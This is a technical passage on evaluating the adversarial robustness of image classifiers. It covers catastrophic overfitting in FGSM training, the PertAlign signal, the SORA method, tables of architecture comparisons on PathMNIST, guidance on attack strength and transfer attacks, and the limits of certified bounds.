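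Teymourian and colleagues tested this picture by varying the length of the FGSM step on a collapsed network. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. On an undistorted surface, the longer step would reduce accuracy more. They call this *epsilon overfitting* because the network has learned to resist particular step lengths instead of all perturbations within the budget.

They also found a cheap warning sign. PertAlign is the cosine of the angle between the input gradient $g$ before the training step and the gradient after it. For a short step $\alpha v$,

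$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \frac{\|(Hv)_\perp\|^2}{\|g\|^2},$$

where $H$ is the input Hessian and $(Hv)_\perp$ is the part of $Hv$ at right angles to $g$. On a linear surface the gradient does not turn, so PertAlign is 1. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Training already computes both gradients, so the measurement adds almost no cost.

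The SORA training method uses the same two gradients to choose the step length. If the slope has halved after a step of 4/255, a quadratic surface would peak at 8/255, and a longer step would overshoot. SORA caps this estimate and gives each pixel value a random step between zero and the capped value, so the network cannot adapt to a single length. On PathMNIST, a PreActResNet-18 trained with SORA reached 35.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 0.4% after plain FGSM training.

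The choice of training method can also change how architectures rank. The next table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST for four residual CNNs. N-FGSM adds strong random noise before its single step. SENet-18 is a ResNet-18 with squeeze-and-excitation.

| Training | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | SENet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1.9% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 19.0% |
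| SORA | 35.5% | 38.9% | 31.7% | 34.8% |
| TRADES | 48.3% | 18.6% | 38.0% | 18.6% |
| 10-step PGD | 50.7% | 48.4% | 49.5% | 47.0% |

SENet-18 does best with N-FGSM, ResNet-18 with SORA, and PreActResNet-18 with the other two methods. After training with 10-step PGD, the method least prone to collapse, all four networks are within four points of each other. Most of the differences in the first and third rows therefore reflect which networks failed to train properly. ResNet-18 and SENet-18 failed in a different way under TRADES. Both scored exactly 18.64% on clean images and under every attack in all three runs, so they evidently assigned every image to the same class.

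Vision transformers may be less prone to catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues found that a small ViT trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 did not collapse, and its PertAlign stayed close to 1, while that of ResNets could fall to about 0.7. But the ViT had only 38% clean accuracy, and a network that fits its training images so poorly may not bend its decision boundary enough to collapse. The same design did collapse on PathMNIST, where its accuracy under AutoAttack was 8.0%, compared with 43.1% after training with two-step PGD.

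### A procedure for comparing designs

A fair comparison starts with a separate training recipe for each architecture, tuned with equal effort on images outside the test set. In the TRADES results, for example, a setting that suited PreActResNet-18 made the closely related ResNet-18 useless. The attack used for tuning should be strong, because tuning against a weak one favours settings that make the attack fail. Liu, Hu and colleagues found that training a ResNet-34 with MART gave 8.1 points more robust accuracy than standard adversarial training under 500-step PGD, but only 3.6 points more under AutoAttack.

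Each design also needs several training runs, with each result reported. Teymourian and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 on TissueMNIST, a dataset of kidney cells, with GradAlign, which penalises changes in gradient direction near each image. Over three runs, accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 15.5% with a standard deviation of 21.9 points. One run at 46.5% and two at zero would give exactly these figures. The average would then be far from all three results, and a single run could have made the design look either good or worthless.

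The next step is to plot loss and accuracy against the number of attack steps and restarts, separately for each architecture. If accuracy is still falling, the attack needs more steps. In tests by Liu, Hu and colleagues, APGD's results settled only after 500 steps in total. A flat curve doesn't prove that the attack is strong enough, because it may be stuck or may be maximising the wrong quantity. On their adversarially trained ResNet-34, SDM fooled 56.9% of images in ten steps, slightly more than PGD did in 500. The comparison therefore needs at least two loss functions, and one of them should depend on the gap between the scores of the right class and the strongest wrong one.

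Testing several budgets shows whether a lead in robustness persists beyond the region where slope alone determines the loss. Very large budgets also test the attack, since accuracy should fall to zero. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, PGD fooled the same ResNet-34 on 99.99% of images. C&W fooled it on only 94.7%, barely more than at a budget of 2, so its failure on the other 5% reflects a weakness in the attack. The tests should also cover several norms, because the ranking can depend on the norm, and each norm needs its own strong attack.

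Gradient-free attacks such as Square can reveal gradient masking that affects every gradient-based attack. If such an attack fools the model on many images where the gradient-based attacks failed, the gradients are misleading. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the gradients are reliable, because random search in thousands of dimensions is inefficient and can miss adversarial examples. A model with a component that could hide gradients should also be tested with an attack adapted to that component, like the one that lowered MeanSparse's scores on RobustBench.

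Transferred attacks don't use the target's gradients, because the attacker makes the perturbations on another network, called the surrogate. Awad and colleagues tested such attacks on ImageNet with four small surrogates and eight larger targets, using a budget of 16/255, four times the usual one. They adversarially trained a copy of each network and took the standard versions' weights from a public collection. The table gives the targets' average accuracy.

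| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Perturbations made on standard surrogates are far too weak to test robust targets usefully. The surrogate's architecture also matters. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy was 9.0% when surrogate and target were both CNNs and 12.0% when both were ViTs. Given the number of pairs of each kind, the overall average of 13.2% implies about 22% when one was a CNN and the other a ViT. Using only CNN surrogates would make ViTs look more robust than they are, so a fair test needs robust surrogates from both families.

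When networks are small enough to verify, certified bounds can show which design is more robust even if attacks miss some perturbations. Certified accuracy, the share of images that a network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because the attack may miss perturbations that cause errors. If design A has a certified accuracy of 50% and design B scores 45% under attack, A is therefore more robust on those test images.

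Certified accuracies are not directly comparable between architectures, though, because the bounds are looser for some designs than for others. The simplest method tracks the range of values each signal can take at each layer. Suppose a residual block adds $-0.5x$ to its input $x$, where $x$ lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The output is $0.5x$, so its true range is $\pm 0.5\epsilon$. A method that treats the shortcut and the correction as independent adds their ranges and gets $\pm 1.5\epsilon$. After ten such blocks, the true range is about $\pm 0.001\epsilon$ and the computed one about $\pm 58\epsilon$. Attention can loosen the bounds further, because it multiplies signals that all depend on the same image. A transformer with a low certified accuracy may therefore be fragile or just hard to certify.
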